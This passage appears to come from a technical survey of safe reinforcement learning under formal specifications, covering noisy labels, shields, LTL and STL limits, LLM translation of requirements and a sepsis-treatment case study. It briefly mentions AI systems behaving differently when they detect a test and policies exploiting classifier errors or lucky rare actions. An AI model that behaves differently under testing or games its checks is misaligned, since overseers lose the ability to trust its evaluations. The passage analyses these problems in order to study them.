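Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, take the sensors' error rates as given and learn the reward machine from unreliable records. Their algorithm, Prob-IRM, works as follows:

1. It records a probability for each proposition at each step of a run.
2. It draws several definite traces from these probabilities and gives more weight to traces that it draws often.
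3. It searches for a machine that is simple and explains most of the weight, so it can ignore traces that are probably misreadings.
4. It learns a new machine when the current one predicts the outcomes of episodes poorly.

The agent must know for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded. The algorithm also assumes that each proposition's probability depends only on its own sensor's reading.

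*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous states and larger experiments. In one of its examples, a single detection may be weak evidence even though the sensor is accurate. Two of the 108 cells in an office have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time in every cell. If the sensor checks each cell once, it makes an average of 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false ones, so a detection is right only 65% of the time, and with the same accuracy most detections of a rarer hazard would be false.

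Prob-IRM has the same flaw because it updates its beliefs as if each reading were independent. If the robot stays in the coffee cell and keeps getting the same reading, the estimated probability that it has found coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, even though the repeated readings add no new information. Parać and colleagues acknowledge this but found it had little effect in their experiments.

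When only the sensors for the first required events were noisy, their agents generally performed about as well as agents with a correct handwritten machine, while an earlier algorithm that ignores noise did much worse. When detections were correct 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, did less well with four, and mostly failed with five. Successful runs without a labelling error become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. When every relevant sensor was noisy, the 2024 version worked reliably only if detections were correct at least about 75% of the time.

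In the coffee task with noise on every relevant sensor, the learned machine outperformed the correct one. With the correct machine, small probabilities of false detections added up until the episode ended too early, and the learned machine slowed this accumulation. Because the learned machine did not correctly describe the task, a proof about it would not be a proof about the task.

The other result comes from an experiment that used trained classifiers as sensors. The researchers scored them by F1, which combines misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The average score was 0.95 for the mail room but only 0.59 for the decorations, the only thing the robot had to avoid. Both Prob-IRM and the handwritten machine fell short of the best performance.

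Prob-IRM has no guarantee. Even with perfect labels, it can alternate forever between two machines, although each switch requires exponentially more runs than the last. The evidence for it is good average performance in two simulated environments.

### Beliefs and belief supports

If the state itself is hidden, the environment is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). After each action, the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state. From its actions and observations, it can compute a belief, which assigns a probability to every state. For example, a drone in fog might compute a 0.95 probability that it is in the intended cell and a 0.05 probability that a gust pushed it one cell further east.

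The belief support is the set of states with a probability above zero, here the two cells. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, but a POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports. If no risk is acceptable, only the support matters, because an unlikely crash is as unacceptable as a likely one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr et al., 2022) builds shields on this idea. With probability one, the agent must avoid certain states and, in some tasks, also reach a target. The winning region contains the supports from which some policy can do this. The shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is also in the winning region. In the fog, if "north" is safe from the intended cell but hits a building from the cell to the east, the shield blocks "north" until an observation rules out the eastern cell. The method for computing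 the winning regions comes from *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020).

For avoidance, this guarantee covers every action the shield allows, both during and after training. It is weaker for reaching a target, because the shield keeps the agent out of dead ends but cannot make it move towards the target. The theorem of Carr and colleagues therefore requires a "fair" policy, which takes every allowed action infinitely often in any state it visits infinitely often. A trained policy that has settled on one action per state may not be fair.

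The designer does not need to know the transition probabilities but must know the graph. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), which builds such shields in parts, assumes a partial model with exactly the same graph as the real POMDP. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues could include extra transitions, which would make them somewhat more cautious. But when the agent also has to reach a target, an extra transition can be harmful, because a nonexistent exit could make a dead end look like part of the winning region.

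The designer also has to know which observations each state can produce and which states are forbidden. The shield therefore works when the agent cannot see the state, but it still relies on the model's states being labelled correctly.

Such a shield also can't make much use of an unreliable detector. If the drone's obstacle detector misses 1% of obstacles, an obstacle is still possible when the detector reports nothing, so the states with an obstacle stay in the support. The shield then has to act as if the drone had no detector. To benefit from the detector, the designer has to accept some risk and use the probabilities.

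### Observations that arrive late

Delayed observation is a milder form of hidden state, because the agent knows where it was a moment ago and what it has done since, but not exactly where it is now. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) constructs shields for this case by adding the worst possible delay to the safety game.

In the water tank example, a shield with up-to-date readings opens a closed valve when the level drops below 2 litres. If the readings are two seconds old, up to 2 litres may have flowed out since, so the shield has to open the valve when the reading drops below 4 litres. With a long enough delay, no action would be safe.

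These shields guarantee safety on every run if the delay never exceeds the assumed maximum and the model covers everything the environment can do. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports tests in the driving simulator Carla, where the shields had to prevent collisions with pedestrians and with other cars at intersections. It also defines the "controllability" of a state as the longest delay under which the state still counts as safe. The 2023 paper leaves good performance in probabilistic environments to future work.

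### What no algorithm can decide

A linear program finds the highest probability of satisfying a formula when the state is visible, but no algorithm can do this for every problem with a hidden state and no deadline. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy that reaches a target with a probability above a given threshold.

The argument holds even for an agent that receives no observations. Its plan is then a fixed sequence of actions, and the POMDP acts as a machine that reads the sequence and accepts it with some probability. Such machines can check the steps of any computer program. An algorithm that could always determine whether some sequence is accepted with high enough probability could therefore also determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

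Settling for an approximate answer does not help, because no algorithm can always distinguish a POMDP where some plan succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from one where every plan succeeds with probability at most 0.01. For the recurrence formula G F a, Baier, Bertrand and Größer showed in 2008 that no algorithm can always determine even whether some policy satisfies it with probability above zero.

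Proofs are still possible for particular POMDPs despite these results. A designer can fix a policy with finite memory and calculate its satisfaction probability exactly, because the policy and the POMDP together form a finite random process. But no general method exists for finding the best policy or for showing that no policy is good enough.

A deadline makes the problem decidable, just as it made PAC learning possible. With a deadline of 30 steps, for example, there are only finitely many histories of actions and observations, so an algorithm can in principle compare every way of responding to them. It is also decidable whether a policy can reach a target with probability one while avoiding certain states, using supports (the sets of states that have positive probability given the history). Both calculations can take exponential time.

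### Labels from images and text

For raw inputs, someone has to supply the labels or a model that produces them. Li and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, on images from the traffic-light task, giving it a written description of each proposition but no training examples. The resulting estimates of the machine's state were nearly as accurate as those from a network trained on correct labels. Newer models would probably do better.

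Even a better model needs a precise definition of each label. "The car runs a red light" is ambiguous when the light changes while the car is in the intersection. If the description does not settle this case, the model's answer becomes part of the specification, even if nobody intended it. Human annotators face the same choice, and a classifier trained on their examples will learn whatever they decided.

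Once the definition is settled, a designer can get a statistical guarantee by checking complete runs. If 299 independent flights contain no labelling error, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of flights contain one. Adding this 1% to the violation probability proved for correct labels gives an upper bound on the real drone's violation probability, as long as the rest of the model is right. Because the test counts whole flights, the bound holds even if errors within a flight are correlated.

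The test flights must use the policy that the operator will deploy and cover the same range of conditions. The test has to start again after any retraining, because the new policy may have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, as the reversing car did. To show that at most one flight in a thousand contains a labelling error, the designer would need about 3,000 error-free flights, and someone would have to check every label in each flight.

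## What can an LTL formula not say about a task?

Even with perfect labels, a proof covers only what the formula expresses. LTL handles order, repetition, conditions and prohibitions well. For example, suppose a drone has to keep patrolling three points, where r, y and g are true, without ever entering a forbidden cell, where c is true. The formula is

G(F r ∧ F y ∧ F g) ∧ G ¬c

A reward that depends only on the drone's current cell is a poor substitute for an LTL formula. If every visit to a point gives a reward of 1, the drone gets the most reward by shuttling between the two closest points and ignoring the third. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* that LTL tasks often have no equivalent reward of this kind. Formulas are also easy to combine, since a new rule can be joined to the others with "and", whereas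 a new reward changes the relative weight of all the others.

But LTL leaves out much that matters in judging a flight, such as how long a breach lasted or how late the parcel was.

### Short breaches, long breaches and worse harms

A run either satisfies a formula or violates it. If c means that a drone is in restricted airspace, the drone violates G ¬c whether it crosses a corner for one step or stays inside for 100. After one step inside, the run can no longer satisfy the formula, so the formula gives the drone no incentive to leave. The budget shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has the same weakness, because it blocks nothing after a violation.

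A designer could add a recovery rule, such as

G(c → (X ¬c ∨ XX ¬c))

which means that the drone never spends three steps in a row in restricted airspace. However, joining this to G ¬c with "and" changes nothing. A run that never enters restricted airspace satisfies the recovery rule automatically, and a run that enters it has already failed. The two formulas need separate probability limits, say 0.99 for G ¬c and 0.9999 for the recovery rule. If the transition probabilities are known, the multi-objective method of Etessami and colleagues can enforce both.

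An LTL formula also cannot express that one kind of harm is worse than another. Suppose a motor fault forces a drone either to enter restricted airspace or to fly low over a crowd (d). Both options violate G ¬c ∧ G ¬d, so a policy that maximises the satisfaction probability may choose either. Preferring one requires numbers, such as a penalty of 1 for the airspace and 50 for the crowd, which LTL cannot represent.

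### Deadlines

F a is true whether the drone delivers its parcel in a minute or in a year. LTL can express a deadline by nesting "next", so "a within three steps" becomes

a ∨ X(a ∨ X(a ∨ X a))

and a deadline of 30 steps takes 30 nested operators. Bounded logics shorten this to F≤30 a. Rens, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains*, also attach a probability. In their notation, P≥0.8 F≤30 a requires delivery within 30 steps with a probability of at least 0.8.

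The notation shortens the formula but not the automaton, which still has to count the steps. If the drone chooses an action ten times a second, a ten-minute deadline is 6,000 steps, and on a map of 400 cells the product MDP can have 2.4 million states. But a formula whose temporal operators all have bounds is finitary, so a PAC guarantee is possible.

Finite-trace LTL applies the same operators to runs that end, which suits a single flight, but some formulas change meaning. On such a run, G F a is true exactly when a holds at the last step, because no later visit can make F a true there. A drone could visit its patrol point only at the final step and still satisfy the formula, so the designer has to express the patrol differently, for instance by limiting the gap between visits.

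Discounted versions of LTL replace true and false with a score that falls with delay. For example, F a might score γᵗ if a first holds at step t. As with a discounted reward, a less reliable policy can then score higher on average than a more reliable one if it makes a true sooner.

### Margins instead of thresholds

LTL works with yes-or-no facts, so a designer has to turn altitude into a proposition such as "below 30 metres". An altitude of 29.9 metres then counts the same as 2 metres. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the numbers. Its basic statements are inequalities, its operators can carry time limits, and every formula has a "robustness", a number that measures how clearly a run satisfies or violates it. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, list the rules for computing it, which include these:

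- The robustness of "altitude > 30" is the altitude minus 30.
- For ¬φ, reverse the sign.
- For φ ∧ ψ, take the smaller of the two values. For φ ∨ ψ, take the larger.
- For G φ, take the smallest value over the time interval. For F φ, take the largest.

Suppose a drone's altitudes are 42, 35, 31 and 38 metres. The margins above 30 metres are 12, 5, 1 and 8, so the robustness of G(altitude > 30) is the smallest of these, 1. If the third altitude were 28 metres, the robustness would be −2, a negative value, which indicates a violation.

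Robustness measures how deep a breach is but not how long it lasts. A second or an hour at 28 metres gives the same value, −2. Robustness also depends on the units. If a drone has 2 metres of altitude and 3 percentage points of battery to spare, the altitude margin is smaller. In feet, the altitude margin is 6.6, so the battery margin is smaller.

### Rules that conflict

Two sensible rules can contradict each other. Suppose the drone must climb after meeting another aircraft (m) and must not climb when its battery is low (l):

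G(m → X climb) ∧ G(l → X ¬climb)

The rules conflict only if m and l hold at the same time. Software that checks formulas for contradictions will find none, because in many runs m and l never hold together. Whether the drone can avoid the combination depends on the environment. With a known model, a designer can calculate the highest achievable probability of satisfying the rules, and a low value exposes the conflict. Without a known model, there is in general no way to tell in advance whether an agent can satisfy a formula, as Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) note in *One Subgoal at a Time*.

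One method trains a single policy to handle many LTL formulas. It splits each formula into subgoals, each with something to reach and things to avoid. If the agent doesn't reach a subgoal within a time limit, it switches to an alternative. If no alternatives remain, the method returns "failure". The task may still have been possible, because an earlier choice of subgoal may have made the solution unreachable. In a simulated world of coloured zones, agents broke a safety rule in 3% to 7% of runs on tasks without an end, compared with 13% to 40% for two earlier methods.

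### A formula for the task, a reward for the quality

Rewards can express matters of degree, which LTL cannot, so some methods use both. Shah and colleagues look for the policy with the highest reward among those with the highest satisfaction probability. Under this rule, no reward can make up for any loss of satisfaction probability. In the earlier four-place town, the drone would have to take both slow routes, even if its operator would accept a satisfaction probability of 0.9.

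In practice, Shah and colleagues maximise R + λV. Here R is the expected discounted reward and V is a score that stands in for the satisfaction probability. V counts visits to accepting states of the automaton, and each visit is worth γ times the previous one, however long the wait between them. The paper proves that the best policy for R + λV also has the highest possible V if

λ > (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ))

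where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, and ε is a lower bound on the gap in V between the best policies and all others. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, λ must exceed 10,000. Designers usually do not know ε, so the paper treats λ as a setting to tune. The proof then no longer shows that the agent puts the formula first.

Learning can also fail because V rewards the agent only at accepting states, and reaching one may take a long and precise sequence of actions. Agents often ignore the formula and collect the ordinary reward instead. Shah and colleagues therefore give partial credit for progress through the automaton, which worked better than earlier rewards in three continuous control tasks.

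### PPO-LTL: violations as costs

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn violations into costs. Their method, PPO-LTL, builds on PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. It works as follows:

1. An automaton monitors each rule during the run.
2. When the agent breaks a rule, the monitor issues a cost, with a weight that reflects how serious the rule is.
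3. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times the cost, with a separate multiplier λ for each rule.
4. After each update, λ rises if the average cost was above a set limit and falls if it was below, but never drops under zero.

The last two steps are a Lagrangian method, in which λ sets how heavily violations are penalized. The weights let a designer rank harms, and repeated violations incur a larger penalty than a single one.

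The experiments used the driving simulator CARLA and Zones, where a robot moves among coloured areas under rules such as "avoid blue until green". The table shows averages over three training runs for five of the agents. PPO-Lagrangian uses costs without temporal formulas.

| Agent | Zones: reward | Zones: wall hits | CARLA: collision rate | CARLA: route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 | 3.7% | 0.262 | 1.3% |
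| PPO with a shield | 15.92 | 12.0% | 0.267 | 7.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.23 | 6.0% | 0.233 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, tighter limit | 17.86 | 4.3% | 0.143 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, looser limit | 18.61 | 4.7% | 0.170 | 23.6% |

On Zones, plain PPO hit walls least often, but wall hits are a poor measure of whether an agent obeys the colour rules. Zhang and colleagues give a violation cost of 56.98 for PPO-Lagrangian but no comparable figure for PPO-LTL, so these results provide little evidence about the formulas. The shielded agent's wall hits show that its shield lacked a conformant model.

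On CARLA, the tighter version of PPO-LTL cut the collision rate by 45%. With only three runs per agent and a spread of about 0.11 in both rates, this could be chance. The paper also counts collisions separately, and there plain PPO did better, with 8 collisions to PPO-LTL's 154. None of the agents drove well, and the best completed less than a quarter of its route. A variant with only a collision rule and no temporal formulas completed 26.9% with a collision rate of 0.193, so it is unclear how much the formulas contributed.

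Reducing violations would not guarantee safety in any case. The multiplier rises only after the agent has incurred costs, so the agent learns by breaking the rules. The limit applies to the average discounted cost, so a single run can exceed it. The agent with the tighter limit does not seem to have met even that average, since its average cost on CARLA was 0.25 and the limit was 0.02.

Zhang and colleagues prove that training approaches the neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy or to λ bring no further improvement. For the cost limit, the theorem's error bound includes a term that does not shrink with more training and is of the same order as the largest possible breach, so the theorem does not rule out a final policy that exceeds the limit.

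### How often people get LTL wrong

People can also make mistakes when writing the formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the study in *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist introducing LTL made a mistake that neither the roboticist nor the rest of the audience noticed. They asked students on a logic course, and researchers who already knew some LTL, to translate short statements from English to LTL and from LTL to English.

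| Group | People | Wrong, English to LTL | Wrong, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 57 | 47% | 23% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 29 | 28% | 15% |
| Students, 2022 | 11 | 47% | 24% |

These rates probably overstate everyday errors, because the questions were the ones that had caused the most trouble in an earlier round. But they were also shorter than many real specifications.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". For a drone that must land when its battery is low, someone might write

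low → X land

The formula low → X land constrains only the first step. A drone that takes off with a full battery satisfies it whatever happens later, and a shield built from it would let the battery run flat. The correct formula is G(low → X land).

When reading formulas, half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 thought that the operator U, like the English word "until", allows the second event never to happen. In fact, U requires the second event to happen. Even *Little Tricky Logic* mistakenly calls (G red) U ¬red unsatisfiable, although the formula is true of every run that starts with the red light off.

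Greenman and colleagues suggest that also asking for one run that satisfies the formula and one that violates it might have prevented some errors. A designer can use the same check. For example, a flight with a full battery at take-off and an empty one an hour later would reveal the missing "always".

### Learning the rule from examples

An expert who cannot write a formula may still recognise unsafe behaviour. Yifru and Baheri start from an STL formula with the thresholds left blank. An expert labels runs of the current policy as safe or unsafe, an optimiser chooses thresholds that fit the labels, and the agent retrains under the new formula. In simulation, the final policies performed about as well as policies trained with the true thresholds.

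Labelling flights as safe or unsafe determines an altitude threshold only roughly. If a flight at 24 metres was unsafe and one at 31 metres was safe, any threshold between those altitudes fits the labels. Narrowing the range requires flying within it, and some of those flights may be unsafe.

Rens and colleagues learn the formula from an expert's labels. The expert marks a state as dangerous if trouble is likely enough within k steps, and the algorithm searches for a formula that is true of all the safe states and none of the dangerous ones. It needs the transition probabilities to test each candidate. The paper's introductory example is a rule that containers of lithium and of water-based substances must be in different trucks within 20 minutes, with 80% certainty. The accompanying formula uses G≤20, which means that they are in different trucks throughout the 20 minutes, but the English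 wording corresponds to F≤20, which means that they are in different trucks at some point in that time.

### Translation by language models

Language models can translate plain English into LTL, but they make many mistakes on complex formulas. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 5,900 sentences. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a formula with the right meaning for 68% of them, or 69% when the prompt included examples. GPT-5.5 scored 63% without examples and 67% with them. On instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48%.

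Earlier work had reported 95% to 100% accuracy on a benchmark of 43 formulas. Bayat and colleagues used 1,475 formulas, many of them much larger, and found that accuracy fell with the size of the formula, the depth of its nesting and the size of its automaton, and depended less on the length of the sentence.

The test is harder than normal use in some ways. A program generated the formulas at random, and language models wrote most of the sentences. The researchers corrected 29% of the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points, so some of the apparent errors came from bad English. Stronger models have appeared since and would probably do better.

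Automatic checks catch few of these errors. The translation system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced a well-formed formula 93.7% of the time, and 86.2% of its outputs were well formed, satisfiable and not trivially true. Only 27.8% had the intended meaning, so about two-thirds of the formulas that passed every check were wrong. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a small model with added grammar rules and examples produced valid formulas about 93% of the time and correct ones about 40% of the time.

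Bayat and colleagues add a human check, in which their software translates the formula back into English by fixed rules and the user confirms the result before the software computes a controller. This should catch many errors, but the rules turn φ U ψ into "φ holds until ψ holds", which is as ambiguous as the English word "until", so a user could approve a formula with the wrong meaning. The steps after translation were far more reliable. When a requirement was translated correctly and the software supported it, the software found a controller 97% of the time, and every controller it found satisfied its formula.

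### Rules that change during operation

A drone may receive a new safety rule mid-flight, for example when it detects an obstacle that is not on its map, and recomputing the shield can take too long. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) list all the safety rules that could apply and compute a shield for each. When several rules apply at once, the combined shield keeps only the actions that all of their shields allow. The method then works backwards, as in an ordinary safety game, to remove the dead ends this creates. With 20 possible rules, the designer prepares 20 shields instead of one for each of the roughly one million combinations.

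A new rule can also arrive too late. If a drone is flying at full speed when a wall comes into sensor range, there may be no safe action left for the new shield to allow. Corsi and colleagues avoid this by treating everything beyond sensor range as unsafe, so the robot always moves slowly enough to stop within the area it can sense. Their robots had no collisions in simulated navigation. Adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than recomputing it. The guarantee holds only if obstacles stay still, the model of the robot's motion is known and has bounded disturbances, and the list of rules is complete.

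Bayat and colleagues let users interrupt the system with any new requirement in plain English. The guarantee then depends on the system's state when the user adds the requirement. For example, if the battery is already at 40%, no controller can satisfy "never let the battery fall below 50%".

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The combination of model, specification and proof is also disputed in AI safety more widely. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that high-risk AI systems should come with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that testing can miss rare failures and systems that behave differently when they detect a test, and they accept probability bounds as well as strict proofs. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is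 Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also doubts that proofs will give strong protection against major AI threats in the near term. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every effect relevant to safety and to err on the side of caution where feasible, but this does not show that anyone can build such a model for an open-ended environment. Dalrymple led a programme on these lines at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped a planned machine-learning phase because it expected general AI progress to supply many of the necessary capabilities. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the programme's likely first applications.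 Engineers can model software and chips far more exactly than the wind over a city, because they design these systems themselves.

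## Could sepsis treatment meet these assumptions?

Sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is far harder to model than a chip. It plays a part in about one in five deaths worldwide. Much of the treatment is intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little of either can leave organs short of blood, and too much is also harmful. Doctors adjust both doses over several days and learn only at the end whether the patient survives. Reinforcement learning suits decisions with delayed feedback, and hospitals have records of many thousands of cases. But these records don't supply known transitions or reliable labels, and the task is hard to express as a formula.

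### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. They turned the records into an MDP as follows:

1. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step by 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results.
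2. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups, which became the states. Two further states stood for discharge and death.
3. They divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, including "none", which gives 25 actions.
4. In 80% of the admissions, they counted how often each state followed each combination of state and action. The observed frequencies became the transition function. They left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
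5. Survival earned a reward of 100 and death a penalty of 100.

Dynamic programming then found the best policy for this model. The agent never treated anyone. On average, its policy used less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. In a second set of 79,073 admissions, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

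Newer systems use neural networks instead of 750 clusters. The AI Clinician is still a useful test case because it is an explicit MDP, so we can check each assumption against its published numbers.

### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from records of other people's decisions. Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which gives each recorded patient a weight. The weight is the product, over all steps, of

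(probability that the new policy picks the recorded dose) / (probability that doctors pick it).

A policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the outcomes. On the second set of admissions, the estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. A value of 84.5 implies that at least about 92% of patients would survive, compared with the 84% who left hospital alive.

Yu and Huang (2023) explain in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that such estimates vary widely when the two policies differ or when treatment takes many steps. Suppose doctors choose the recommended dose 60% of the time, independently at each step. Only about three of the 3,417 patients in the Boston validation set would then match the policy at all 14 steps. Komorowski and colleagues gave the other patients some weight by having the policy choose a different dose 1% of the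 time. But a single mismatch can still reduce a patient's weight more than 2,000-fold, so a few patients can determine the result.

In a 2019 critique, Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the doctors' policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the method then counts only patients who received neither treatment, who are the healthiest. They argued that their own policy does not benefit from this bias because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. Their explanation is convincing for the no-treatment policy, but it also shows that the method can rank a harmful policy above good care. Giving more vasopressor also does not rule out subtler differences between patients whose treatment matched the AI policy and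 those whose treatment did not.

The critics also objected that four-hour steps are too coarse and that the system ignores short-term targets such as blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the steps were coarse, but defended long-term survival as the outcome that matters to patients. They also wrote that the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly.

In *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022) avoid importance sampling because there is often too little data to match exact treatment sequences. Instead, they generate new patient histories from estimated transition probabilities, and report a recovery rate more than 3% above the doctors'. This result depends on how accurate those probabilities are.

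### Ten observations per dose

The AI Clinician's 13,666 training patients averaged 14.42 steps each, or about 197,000 in total. Its 750 states and 25 actions form 18,750 state-action pairs, so each pair has about 10.5 observations on average. Doctors choose some doses often and others almost never, so many pairs have fewer.

The Clopper-Pearson intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for robust shields show how little this establishes. Each pair has 752 possible next states, which makes about 14.1 million transitions. Sharing a total error probability of 5% among them gives τ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ for each. If a transition never occurred in 10.5 observations, the upper limit on its probability is

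u = 1 − (τ/2)^(1/10.5) ≈ 0.85.

So even if no recorded patient died in the step after a certain dose, the risk of death in that step could be as high as 85%. With intervals this wide, no robust shield could meet a useful limit on mortality. Lowering u to 1% would take about 2,000 observations per pair, or 2.6 million patients. Doctors would also have to choose each of the 25 doses equally often, which would mean deliberately giving many patients the wrong treatment.

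This is a worst-case calculation because it treats every state and dose as unrelated to the others. Similar patients tend to respond similarly, and physiology rules out many transitions. A model that used this knowledge would need far less data, but its guarantee would depend on the knowledge being correct. Even a single interval is wide when data are scarce. If 20 patients receive a dose and none dies, the 95% interval for the risk of death still extends to 17%.

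Komorowski and colleagues tested their transition function by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model built from observed frequencies automatically reproduces the average mortality and length of stay in its training data, apart from the effect of any transitions left out.

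For example, suppose half the patients in a state recover after one step and the other half die after three. The model gives a probability of 0.5 of staying in the state, 0.25 of recovery and 0.25 of death. It correctly predicts an average stay of two steps and a mortality of 50%. But it gives patients who have already spent two steps in the state a 50% chance of recovery, although all of them die. The state violates the Markov property, and the simulation test cannot detect this.

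### When the transition table is known

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) rebuilds the AI Clinician's MDP as a public benchmark with 716 states. Its transition table is fully known, so a guarantee proved from that table would hold exactly for the benchmark, but Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the benchmark to draw conclusions about real treatment.

They allow an action in a state only if the records contain more than 20 examples of it. With this threshold, the best policy has a survival rate of 88%, compared with 77% in the data. When they lowered the threshold to 5, the value from the original study, the best policy's survival rate rose to 96%. They suspect that this policy exploited rare treatments that had happened to turn out well. When they removed some allowed actions at random, results also varied more with the lower threshold, as one would expect if they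 were right.

The benchmark is also unsuitable for testing whether an agent avoids dangerous doses. If the agent picks a dose that doctors rarely or never gave in that state, the model replaces it with a common one chosen at random. An extreme overdose therefore has the same effect as ordinary care. This is one reason why random dosing gives a survival rate of 78%, the same as the model's estimate for doctors.

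Limiting an agent to well-documented actions is a common precaution in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of records. Training this way cannot harm anyone, but it gives the agent no way to test its conclusions. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, add other precautions. They reduce the number of actions to nine, use a physiological model to infer hidden aspects of the patient's condition, and train several networks on resampled data to estimate how uncertain the results are. In the patients they examined, the system became less certain as a patient deteriorated, when a doctor would most need advice.

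### What the doctor could see

The agent needs to know what happens if it chooses a certain dose, but the records show what happened when a doctor chose it, often for reasons that nobody wrote down. Suppose two groups of equal size look identical in the records, but doctors can tell at the bedside which patients are sicker:

| Group | Mortality without vasopressor | Mortality with vasopressor | Share given vasopressor |
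|---|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Sicker | 50% | 40% | 80% |

The drug helps both groups, but most patients who receive it are in the sicker group, so recorded mortality is 33% with the drug and 18% without it. If everyone received it, mortality would be 22.5%, and if nobody did, 30%. This is confounding, and more data does not remove it. A million records would give a very narrow interval around 33%, but for an agent that cannot see what the doctor saw, the correct estimate of mortality with the drug is 22.5%.

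Nanayakkara and colleagues found that, among patients who later died, their agents recommended vasopressors more and more often as death approached. Doctors gave them only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. Families often decide with the doctor to stop extraordinary measures, but these decisions were missing from the data, so an agent could wrongly learn that stopping vasopressors caused the deaths. Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude such patients by removing those whose vasopressors had stopped and who died within 24 hours of the end of data collection, but a rule like this cannot identify every patient whose treatment was withdrawn.

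Confounding has also affected research on when to start vasopressors. According to the review *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock* (2026), the results of observational studies conflict, largely because illness severity influences when treatment starts. Two large randomised trials found that starting early for everyone did not improve survival.

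### Labels from incomplete tests

To use blood pressure or lactate as a proposition, the designer needs its value at every step. Böck and colleagues had to fill in 39% of the values across 53 variables after dividing the records into one-hour steps. Only three variables were at least 95% complete. They note that some values are missing because doctors saw no need for the test, so the gaps are not random. Estimates based on similar patients who were tested may therefore be misleading.

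Averaging measurements over a time step can hide a dangerous period even when no measurements are missing. If a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 mmHg for one hour and 75 for the next three, the four-hour average is about 69. The proposition "pressure is below 65" is then false for the whole step, although the patient spent an hour below that threshold.

Clustering also makes labels ambiguous. Each state in the AI Clinician is a group of similar descriptions, some of which may have a pressure above 65 and others below, but a labelling function must assign a single value to the whole state. The designer could split each state by label, but each new state would have less data. Three yes-or-no labels could turn 750 states into as many as 6,000 and reduce the observations per state-action pair from 10.5 to 1.3.

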